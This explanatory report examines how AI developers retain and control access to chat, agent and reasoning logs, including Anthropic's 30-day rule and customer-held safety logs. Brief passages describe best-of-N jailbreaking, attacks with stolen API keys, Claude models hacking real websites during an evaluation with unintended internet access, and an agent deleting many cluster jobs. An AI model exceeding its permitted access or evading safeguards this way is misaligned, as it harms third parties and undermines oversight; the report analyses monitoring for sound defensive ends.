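# Keeping AI conversation and agent logs without letting staff read them freely

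## What AI companies store and who can read it

Companies that run AI chatbots and agents store much of what people type, what the models reply and, increasingly, what the models do on a user's behalf. The records let users return to old conversations. Engineers use them to find faults and train later models, and safety staff search them for misuse. They also contain details of illnesses, quarrels, business plans and anything else users have discussed with the chatbot.

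Retention and access authorization are different decisions, though people arguing about these records tend to treat them as one. Retention means keeping a record for a stated time after the system has answered the request that produced it. Access authorization is the rule and procedure for deciding who may open a stored record, for what reason and with whose approval. A company can store a conversation for years and let almost nobody read it, or have software check it on arrival and store nothing. The open question is whether AI developers should make the two decisions separately, under different rules and perhaps with different people in charge.

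### One conversation from first message to deletion

Suppose a woman on the free plan of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, asks which of her mother's heart pills would be dangerous in a large dose. Anthropic stores her question and Claude's reply in encrypted form under her account. Programs called classifiers also screen the exchange, sorting the text into categories of possible harm and giving it a score.

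According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a conversation until the user deletes it. Deleting it removes it from the user's chat history immediately and from the company's back-end systems within 30 days. If the user has allowed Anthropic to train on their chats, a copy with their identity removed may stay in the training pipeline for up to five years.

A question about heart pills can come from someone caring for a parent or someone planning a poisoning, and an automated classifier may flag it as possible misuse. If the software classifies the chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The published retention periods make no exception for mistaken flags.

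By default, Anthropic bars its employees from reading a user's conversation, unless the user shares it as feedback or the company may need to review it to enforce its usage policy. In a policy review, designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read it on a need-to-know basis. This is tiered review, which means screening records in stages, usually with software first and then a few people. Each stage covers fewer records but shows more of their content.

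A careful company also keeps an audit trail, a record of who opened which data, when and for what stated reason. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, says it monitors and logs all access to user content in its consumer services. An audit trail is less useful if the people whose access it records can secretly change it, so engineers can build it as a tamper-evident log, in which deleting or altering an entry leaves a detectable trace.

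### Chats, agent trajectories and chains of thought

The heart-pill exchange is a user chat, the most familiar kind of record. A chat can reveal more than the user meant to say. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Jennifer King, who led a Stanford comparison of six US developers' privacy policies, describes how a system could infer a health problem from a request for low-sugar recipes and pass that inference on to advertising and eventually to an insurer. The example is hypothetical, but the inference takes no special skill. Chats also show what the model tells people, where it goes wrong and which tricks get past its safeguards.

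Agents leave a bigger record than conversations do. An agent is a model that carries out a task through other software, for example by browsing websites, running code or sending email. Its trajectory is the full record of the task, including its messages, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other programs) and their results. OpenAI keeps the browsing history and screenshots of ChatGPT's agent until the user deletes them, and then takes up to 90 days to remove them. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists screen captures from a remote browser and cookies that hold a user's website logins among the data Google collects through its Gemini assistant. A trajectory can also expose people who never used the product, such as a colleague whose email the agent opened. For anyone studying the model, the trajectory is the best evidence of what the agent did, as opposed to what it reported at the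 end.

Logs can also include the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. This text may contain a guess about the user, such as that she is a minor or in distress, even though she never typed this and may never see it. It may also show that the model noticed a test or looked for a way around a restriction. Researchers cannot treat it as a complete account of how the model reached its answer, but without it their only evidence is the model's behaviour.

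Developers treat the three differently, and often keep the most revealing record longest. Many businesses reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Some of them have zero data retention (ZDR), meaning the AI provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing them. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a model's thinking qualifies for ZDR, so for these customers Anthropic keeps neither the reasoning nor the answer. Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents, does not qualify because its sessions need stored state to work, and its transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. Where a business can use Anthropic's compliance interface to retrieve transcripts of coding and office agent sessions on employees' own machines, Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years by default.

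### Four ways to combine keeping and reading

Consumer chats come nearest to being both kept and widely readable, though none of the three companies publishes a rule that lets any employee read any chat. If a Gemini user leaves the "Keep Activity" setting on, human reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of chats to judge the answers and suggest better ones. Google detaches the chats from the user's account before contractors see them. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals, and advises people not to enter anything confidential.

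A company can also keep records but restrict who can read them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the retained text by default, but a small set of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled path. These reviewers cannot suppress or alter the log of their access.

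Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), companies generally screen conversations live without storing them. Anthropic does not store the customer's text, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. However, Anthropic may hold flagged content for up to two years, and OpenAI retains any uploaded image that its software marks as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check it.

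A downloaded model running on someone's own computer is a clear example of a system where no company stores or screens the conversation. Hosted services rarely avoid both storage and screening. OpenAI lists no retention of any kind for audio transcription through its API, but that does not rule out software checking the audio as it passes through.

### Five questions inside the word "access"

A company's statement that it has no access to a customer's data can be true but incomplete. A full account would answer five separate questions: who holds the data, who holds the encryption key, whether software may read the data, whether people may read it, and what else anyone may use it for.

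A developer and an AI company can each hold a log of the same request. Developers who build on Gemini can keep logs of their traffic in their own Google Cloud project, and Google's *Data logging and sharing* distinguishes these from the logs that Google holds to monitor abuse. For one common type of request, the developer's log has been on by default in projects created since 26 October 2026. Switching it off does not affect Google's copy. Under some newer business arrangements, the only copy stays with the customer, and the provider's software can read it there.

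Reading an encrypted record requires its key. A customer-managed key is one that the customer controls, so the customer can refuse or withdraw the provider's ability to decrypt. OpenAI offers this option, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. On Google's cloud platform, however, the customer's key does not encrypt the prompt logs that Google keeps for abuse monitoring, so withdrawing the key does not stop Google from reading them. Google's office software offers a stricter option, client-side encryption. According to Google, none of its systems or employees has the technical means to read content encrypted this way, which also means that Gemini cannot work on it.

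Company statements mislead most often about what software can read. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see data from a promise that systems cannot. To scan a conversation for misuse, a program has to decrypt it and process the text, wherever the text is stored. The article adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe.

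Staff access to a record can depend more on the customer's contract than on the record's content. Google lets authorized employees assess suspicious prompts from cloud customers on its standard online terms, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. OpenAI allows authorized staff and contractors to read consumer chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models.

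A list of reasons for access doesn't specify who decides whether one applies. A stricter design would require an access warrant, which is approval to open particular records, given in advance for stated reasons by someone other than the person who wants to read them. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published consumer rules mention such a warrant. Systems that require prior approval usually also need break-glass access, which is emergency access without that approval, recorded and reviewed afterwards.

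Purpose limitation is the rule that data kept for one purpose may not be reused for another, incompatible one. Under Google's *Additional usage policies*, the company uses its abuse logs from the Gemini API only to enforce its policies and never to train models. Anthropic allows itself more uses of consumer chats. According to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company may use flagged conversations to improve its internal safety models or advance its safety research. The question about heart pills could therefore be used to train a classifier to detect poisoners.

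### Default periods in December 2026

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets the same basic rule for personal and business accounts, except that a business can set its own schedule. Retention periods for Claude business accounts come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and, for large customers, from its *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. Anthropic's documents disagree about its API. The first of these pages promises deletion within 30 days, while the developer documentation says the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for its strongest models. The table gives the longer period.

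| Company | Product | Default period | Flagged or human-reviewed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons; no fixed limit |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, business workspaces | Until deletion by the user or under workspace policy, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons; no fixed limit |
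| OpenAI | API abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; no fixed limit |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | Indefinite, unless the customer sets a period of 30 days or more | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
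| Google | Gemini, personal | 18 months; 72 hours with "Keep Activity" off | Reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| Google | Gemini app, business | 18 months; administrators may choose 3 or 36 | No human review without permission |
| Google | Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period stated |
| Google | Gemini on Google Cloud, standard terms | No abuse log unless software detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |

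The long retention periods in the third column are mostly for convenience, since people want to return to their old chats. When a company keeps API traffic mainly to catch abuse, it keeps it for only one or two months unless something looks suspicious. Safety monitoring therefore accounts for only a small part of the data these companies hold.

A legal hold, a duty to preserve data for a legal case, also overrides all of these periods. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including those users had already deleted, for a copyright suit brought by the *New York Times*.

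### Misuse missed, and harm from what was kept

A company that keeps no records may miss misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic cites "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. It also cites espionage and data extortion campaigns, whose separate steps can look like routine programming. A classifier that discards each request after checking it cannot compare it with later ones. Storing only the classifier's scores would help a little, since a run of near misses from one account would stand out, but an investigator could not read the requests to see what the person had been trying to do. Anthropic bases its argument on how such attacks work and gives no count of attacks that went unnoticed because records were not kept.

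The opposite worry is that keeping the logs can itself cause harm. A thief can copy them, an employee can browse them, and the company can find new uses for them. The Stanford team found in 2025 that all six developers it examined trained on consumer chats by default and that some kept them indefinitely, and Stanford HAI reports that most were not taking steps to remove children's input. Strict access rules restrain employees and, with separately held keys, may slow a thief. They offer much less protection against a court, which can order a company to open any logs it can access.

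## Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved partners. As a condition of using either model, Anthropic would keep every prompt and reply for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts promised zero data retention. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, advice to corporate buyers from the analyst firm Forrester, warned that using either model voids such an agreement for that traffic and that customers cannot opt out.

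Little changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to switch retention on for each workspace that would use the new models, and on Microsoft's cloud they needed a separate subscription. Those who bought Claude through Amazon or Google also had to enable retention, though the stored text stays in that provider's cloud. Older Claude models kept their old terms. By December, Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) listed six models under the rule: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic adds a model when it judges that the model's abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a large step up and would make misuse more dangerous.

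### Twenty requests that each look harmless

OpenAI accepts Anthropic's premise that some misuse can be seen only across many requests, although it was promising its business customers that they could keep zero retention. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it. A network administrator might ask either question as part of routine work.

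A made-up example shows how such weak evidence adds up. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary user to send a certain kind of request. By Bayes' rule, each such request doubles the odds that the account is malicious. After one request the odds are about two in a million, and no sensible reviewer would open the account on that basis. If 20 such requests arrive, and each counts as separate evidence, the odds become:

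1/1,000,000 × 2²⁰ ≈ 1.05

The probability is about 0.1% after 10 requests, 3% after 15, 51% after 20 and 97% after 25, so most of the rise comes after the 15th request. A program that scores each request alone and keeps no record of it would give a probability of two in a million every time.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that once we know whether the sender is an attacker, one request tells us nothing about the next. But real requests come in related sequences. A security tester hired to break into a client's network, for example, asks the same questions as an attacker, in the same order. Suppose one innocent account in a thousand belongs to such a tester. An innocent account is then at least a thousandth as likely as a malicious one to produce the whole sequence, so the sequence can multiply the odds that an account is malicious by at most a thousand,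 however long it gets. Those odds never rise above one in a thousand, so about 999 of every thousand accounts with this pattern would be innocent.

The calculation also assumes that the requests can be traced to one sender. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes sophisticated misuse as many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. An attacker who divides 20 requests among ten accounts leaves each account at about four in a million, unless something else links the accounts.

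Multiplying the odds requires storing only a running score for each account, which is much less intrusive than storing the conversations. The text matters for checking the two assumptions: whether 20 requests are the steps of an attack or a tester's checklist, and whether several accounts belong to one person. Even in the simple version, about half the accounts that reach 20 requests are innocent, so someone would need to read the content before banning anybody. Anthropic publishes no real figures of this kind on its help page and does not explain there why it chose 30 days instead of 10 or 90.

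### From a flag to a human reader

Automated safety systems scan the stored text first. If they flag nothing, Anthropic normally deletes it unread after 30 days. If they flag something, an approved reviewer can open the text, and the access is logged. Anthropic's usual two-year limit for flagged content then replaces the 30-day limit. A legal hold also stops deletion. Some customers can add their own encryption key and a log of Anthropic's access to their data.

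This separates storing text from reading it, but Anthropic controls both. Its software flags the text and its reviewers read it. The procedure described on the help page does not require a second person to approve each reading, so it is weaker than an access warrant. The access log can reveal an improper reading only after it happens, and only if someone other than the reviewer checks the log.

In June and July, Anthropic referred customers to a technical white paper on its Trust Center, the site where it publishes security documents. The paper covered the threats to the retained data and the privacy controls around it. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* gives its title as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. By December, Anthropic had removed the reference from the help page and rewritten the short summary of the protections that remained there.

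### The June wording and the July wording

The help page's original wording survives because lebovic (2026) shared the page on the forum Hacker News at the launch, in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. By late July, Anthropic had changed the page in several places.

| Subject | 9 June 2026 | Late July 2026 onwards | What the change permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for reading | A flag, or the customer's written request | A "controlled access path", with a flag given as an example | Reading on grounds the page does not list |
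| Seriousness of a flag | Potential serious harm | Potential harm | Reading over lesser matters |
| Copying | Review tools prevent export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned | Taking text out of the review tool |
| Exception to deletion | Text is part of a safety investigation | Automated systems have flagged the text | Keeping text longer before any person has looked at it |
| Purpose of retention | Trust and safety | Safety work | Possibly research as well as enforcement |

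The first change matters most. In June Anthropic promised that conversations would be read on only two grounds. The later text gives one example of a permitted reason without ruling out others. Under the published rule, an engineer could now read conversations to find out why a classifier had failed, provided Anthropic had set up a controlled path for it. The change may have an innocent explanation. A court order, for instance, might require someone to open a conversation that no software had flagged and no customer had asked about, which the June wording didn't allow.

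The ban on copying may have been impractical too, since investigators sometimes need to pass evidence to the police or to a victim. But while the log records that a reviewer opened a conversation, Anthropic does not say on the page that the log will track copies or that automatic deletion will remove them.

Mistaken flags matter more under the new exception to deletion. Under the June wording, text stayed past 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation, which suggests that someone had decided to open one. Now a classifier's mistaken flag is enough to keep it. A security tester whose work resembles an attack could have months of client material in the store without anyone at Anthropic having judged it suspicious. Anthropic's list of covered models still uses the older safety-investigation wording, so its two current pages are inconsistent.

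One edit may have made the promise stricter. The restriction applied to Anthropic "employees" in June and now applies to "personnel", which usually includes contractors. The published rule would allow Anthropic to read more conversations, but the edits aren't evidence that it has done so since July. The June page also carried endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, and Stripe's chief praised Anthropic's transparency about data handling. Both endorsements were gone by late July.

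### Customers who refused

Some objections came within a day or so. In the discussion that lebovic started, a user called pseudosavant objected that Anthropic had promised to delete the data after 30 days only "in almost all cases", which the commenter took to mean that the company could keep data for as long as it wanted. The commenter also pointed out that for a programmer using a coding agent, "all traffic" is in effect the entire codebase.

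According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models, and Microsoft restricted their use inside the company. Anthropic later said regulated customers had told it that if they let a new supplier hold their data, they might have to notify all their own customers and amend contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. Tighter control over Anthropic's reviewers would not have been enough for these firms, because Anthropic would still have held their data.

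The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, refused for another reason. It keeps some of its test questions secret because a model that has already seen them could score well without reasoning. It therefore requires a zero-retention agreement from every company whose models it tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the retention rule would have applied to the private questions. Anthropic had promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data, but the foundation could not check that promise, and a leak would have spoiled the questions for testing every later model too.

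*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that customers cannot tell when Anthropic might change its definition of unsafe behaviour and so begin to flag and read prompts it had previously left alone. The article contrasts this with large cloud companies, which customers expect to stay out of their data unless a warrant, court order or similar legal process requires otherwise. Unlike the banks' objection, this objection concerns access, so Anthropic could partly address it without shortening retention. It could publish its criteria, although that would help attackers avoid them, or let an outside auditor examine a sample of flags.

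In its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. But it called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic's willingness to risk losing business suggests that it believes the rule is needed, but is poor evidence that it is right.

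Less than three weeks later, Anthropic relaxed the rule. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers can hold the logs themselves, and offered eligible companies temporary zero retention on Fable for their own internal applications. Live classifiers still screen that traffic. If stored logs are essential, this is an odd gap to leave open for months. The best defence of the exemption is that a known bank using Claude internally is much less likely to be an attacker than a stranger with a credit card. If the odds that the bank is an attacker start at one in a billion, 20 suspicious requests raise them only to about one in a thousand. But that reasoning fails if someone steals the bank's credentials, because the thief then benefits from the bank's good reputation. Anthropic cites stolen credentials as one of its main reasons for monitoring business customers.

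### What stored records have caught

The most direct evidence comes from the same risk report. According to the summary in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers take over an account or an API key, the code that lets a customer's software use the model, and turn Claude against the customer's own systems, data or staff. The company caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Such cases are relevant to Anthropic's argument, but the summary gives no number or details. It also gives no information on whether any involved ZDR customers, the only group whose data the June rule newly captured, so Anthropic could have found them all in traffic it was already storing.

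Anthropic's threat intelligence reports, which describe people its investigators have caught misusing Claude, contain far more detail. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal whose data theft and extortion may have affected at least 17 organizations in a single month. Investigators can recognize the scale of such a campaign much more easily when they can compare the requests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one involved Fable or Mythos, and it was a case of distillation, in which someone harvests a model's answers to train another model. The cases therefore don't show that the June rule caught anything. The lack of other Fable or Mythos cases is also hard to interpret, because Fable had been on sale for less than three months and has stronger safeguards than the models the attackers used.

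The cases do show that attackers can operate for weeks and hide their requests among legitimate ones. One group of extortionists stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. His software rotated the keys so that his requests mixed with the owners' requests.

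A simple running score fails when an attacker and the key's owner use the same key. Suppose the owner sends 10,000 ordinary requests, each 0.1% less likely to come from a malicious account than from an innocent one. Together they cut the odds that the account is malicious by a factor of about 22,000. The hacktivist's 20 suspicious requests would have brought those odds to even on their own, but with the owner's requests included, the chance would be about 47 in a million. An investigator has to separate the two users, which is much easier with the text of the requests than with a total score. But both sets of attackers kept going for weeks even though Anthropic had enough records to reconstruct what they did.

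Some cases began outside the company. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russian networks in Africa. Records of the account's activity then helped staff trace the work to a local radio station and to the Russian organization behind it. In another case, investigators connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account, partly because the sites shared hosting. Anthropic does not report for each case whether live screening had already flagged some of the requests, so nobody outside the company can work out how many cases live screening would have missed.

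The best case for keeping text, rather than just scores, comes from a mistake Anthropic made. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the company's contractors. About 50,000 people used the models without these classifiers. According to rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their flags, so Anthropic had no scores to review. It instead ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse.

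This check was useful, and it would have been impossible if Anthropic had stored only classifier results. But it supports a longer retention period than the June rule sets, because the fault lasted eleven months and a 30-day store would have covered only the last month.

In another incident in the risk report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

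A complete record is of little use until someone searches it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points to an evaluation in which Claude models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to do a large review of past runs.

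## Logs held by the customer and read only by software

Software can search stored text without any employee seeing it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the stored text stays in the customer's own cloud account. This is similar to how US phone companies kept their own call records for government searches after 2015. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August and began rolling it out to API customers on 22 September. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that it had entered public beta.

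Neither system covers personal accounts, so neither would help the woman who asked about heart pills. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI's system is only for eligible business and API customers, and Anthropic designed its own for enterprises.

### A stolen key at an insurance company

Suppose a thief steals an insurance company's API key and sends 20 requests over nine days, mixed in with the insurer's ordinary traffic. In separate requests, the thief asks how a brand of remote-access software checks passwords, how to list a network's administrator accounts, and how to compress a large folder without slowing the server. The insurer's engineers might ask any of these questions.

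If the insurer uses an OpenAI model with zero data retention (ZDR), each request still reaches OpenAI in readable form, because the model has to read it to answer. Classifiers still check each request on its own. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, summarizes OpenAI's setup guide on what happens next. If a classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the insurer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the insurer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy.

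OpenAI's software can then examine related records together. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the insurer receives the resulting alert in full, while OpenAI receives only the category of suspected activity and its severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The insurer's security staff look up the requests in their own systems, find that no engineer sent them and cancel the key. If OpenAI has suspended the account by mistake, the insurer can appeal and choose whether to send OpenAI the relevant text.

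How well the system can detect a malicious account depends on which exchanges it stores. In the made-up calculation used earlier for Anthropic's 30-day rule, 20 suspicious requests brought the odds that an account was malicious to about even, but ten gave a probability of only 0.1%. If OpenAI's system stores and compares only half of the thief's 20 requests, the probability therefore stays at 0.1%. Suppose instead that the classifier refers none of them and the system samples 10% of all traffic. The thief would then have to send about 200 such requests within 30 days before the software had 20 to compare. OpenAI can reduce this problem by referring exchanges on very weak suspicion, but the system would then store more innocent text. It could also keep scores for requests whose text it does not store. OpenAI's announcement does not include the referral threshold or the sampling rate.

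Anthropic's system lets the insurer choose separately whether to store the data in its own cloud account, encrypt it with its own key and have only software review it. If it chooses all three, its prompts and Claude's replies go to its own storage as what Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic, which suggests a fuller record than OpenAI's selected exchanges. The software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a credential, so it is meant to catch attackers like the insurer's thief.

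When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. The insurer can fetch the alert from its own storage or through an API, and feed it into the software that collects its other security alerts. Many more of the insurer's employees can probably read that software than the original records, so an alert that quoted the requests would expose them to more people. An investigator who wants the text has to open the original records under the insurer's access rules.

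Anthropic leaves the investigation to the customer. Its announcement does not mention a way to appeal or say whether Anthropic's staff also learn of the flag, so the insurer cannot tell from it whether Anthropic might suspend the account. The answer may also depend on the cloud, because on Amazon Bedrock and Google's own version of the service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment.

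Customers give up some features. According to Anthropic's documentation, batch processing and its hosted service for running agents do not work under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. On the strongest models, a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, which force a reply into a fixed format. Anthropic's API does not always block a feature that falls outside the arrangement, so an engineer who switches on Anthropic's code execution tool can leave data on Anthropic's servers for up to 30 days without seeing an error message.

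A more serious question is whether Anthropic's two-year rule for flagged content covers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The same documentation lists this system as one of three data arrangements, alongside older ZDR contracts and one for health data. The rule appears under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", where the text mentions ZDR and the health arrangement but doesn't specify whether the new system is included. Applying the rule to it would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, reported by Pogorelec, that it keeps no copy once the data has moved to the customer's storage. A bank's lawyers should want this settled in the contract, since flagged text is likely to include the material the bank least wants a supplier to hold.

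### OpenAI's three sets of terms

OpenAI's announcement was mostly about customers who keep ZDR. Its developer documentation also covers customers whose ZDR OpenAI decides to end for a particular model.

| | ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The customer qualifies and sets up its own storage | OpenAI makes a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer | The same, where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks |
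| Notice | Not applicable | In writing, in advance | In writing, in advance |
| Where stored text sits | The customer's cloud storage | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | With OpenAI, if classifiers flag it |
| Who may read it | Software, and people at OpenAI only if the customer shares it | Software, and people only if the law requires it | Software, and people at OpenAI if classifiers flag it |
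| Suspected child abuse images | OpenAI keeps them for a person to check | OpenAI keeps them for a person to check | Flagged content is already open to human review |

OpenAI used to call Private Retention "Eyes Off", which described it better, because OpenAI keeps the text but its staff aren't allowed to look at it. OpenAI says it encrypts these logs, but the documentation doesn't specify who holds the key. The August announcement described a planned option in which OpenAI would store text that only the customer's key could unlock. If OpenAI holds the key to the Private Retention logs, only a company rule keeps its staff from reading them.

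OpenAI needs a much stronger reason to switch on Safety Retention than to read the logs kept under it. It can impose Safety Retention only where reasonably necessary to deal with "severe risk activity". Once it is in force, a person may read anything that a classifier marks as a potential violation of OpenAI's usage policies or the customer's agreement. OpenAI could therefore switch a company to Safety Retention over a suspected cyberattack, then read one of its chats because a classifier flagged a possible minor breach. OpenAI makes both decisions and needs no access warrant for either, although the advance notice gives the customer a chance to stop using the model.

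OpenAI makes an exception for child abuse images because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Few people would object to this exception, but it means the software can already pass flagged content to an OpenAI employee. OpenAI controls both the policy and the code that limit this to one category of image.

### What the customer's key protects

Wells Fargo, one of the banks that Anthropic consulted, described the arrangement in an endorsement on Anthropic's website: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." With a customer-managed key, the customer controls whether the files can be decrypted as well as where they are stored.

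According to OpenAI's general description of its customer keys, the customer creates a key in a cloud company's key service, and the key never enters OpenAI's systems. The customer then gives OpenAI a limited role that lets it use the service to encrypt and decrypt data. OpenAI's software therefore has standing permission to use a key that it cannot copy. For Private Safety Processing, Convective reports that OpenAI's own key is not enough to decrypt a stored record if the customer has switched on its own key.

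This arrangement protects the stored records well. A thief who breaks into OpenAI finds only an index and pointers. If the customer withdraws permission, OpenAI's software can no longer read even the old records. Cloud key services can also log each use of a key, which gives the customer an audit trail that the AI company cannot alter. But that log shows only that a program decrypted a record, not what the program did with the text.

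The key also doesn't protect a request while the model is answering it, because the text is then readable in the memory of the provider's servers. OpenAI's promise that its personnel cannot see the content is useful, since it rules out curious employees browsing it. But employees write and can change the software that reads the content, so the customer has to trust every update as well.

An update could make the signal more revealing without anyone at OpenAI opening a conversation. A signal that picks one of four categories reveals no more than the answers to two yes-or-no questions. But if engineers could add categories freely, they could add "discusses a merger" or "mentions a journalist" and learn which records matched. The answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰). The privacy of a "narrowly defined" signal therefore depends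 on who can redefine it and whether the customer would notice.

Even an accurate signal reveals something about the customer. If a law firm's logs trigger an alert about biological weapons, OpenAI could learn what kind of client the firm has taken on. OpenAI needs the category and severity to decide whether to act, so it can't remove this leak without giving up enforcement.

### Proving which program is running

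Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the hard part of such a system is verifying it rather than building it. Security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation, he said, according to *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. A customer can confirm that the records are in its own storage, but not easily that the program reading them does only what the provider promised.

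Confidential computing could help with this. It uses processors that run a program in an area of memory designed so that even the machine's administrators cannot read it. Remote attestation proves which program is running there. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.

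The insurer could use this proof to enforce a promise that it now has to take on trust. Its key service would check the signature and compare the hash with that of a version the insurer had approved. If the signature was valid and the hashes matched, the service would release the decryption key only to the protected program. If the provider later added a category for mergers, the new version would have a different hash, and the service would withhold the key until the insurer approved the change.

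Apple has run a system of this kind since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle some AI requests from iPhones, and a phone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has published for inspection.

Attestation uses a matching hash to show which code ran, but someone still has to read that code to know what it does. AI companies may not want to publish code that attackers could study, although they could show it to an auditor. The classifier is a neural network, and even an auditor with the whole network can't list everything it will flag. If only the safety scanner runs in protected memory, attestation doesn't cover the servers that generate the model's replies. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into protected memory.

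Updates are also difficult, because a provider that discovers a new attack wants a new classifier running within a day, but each customer would have to approve it first. A customer that approves every version automatically gains little from the check beyond a record of which versions ran. The exception for child abuse images would still exist, but an auditor could see it in the code and confirm that there are no others.

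Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, has proposed using these techniques for safety checks. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a talk by Tetali, names encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation as ways to provide stronger guarantees than policy alone. It also lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems, and calls the subject "an open area of exploration".

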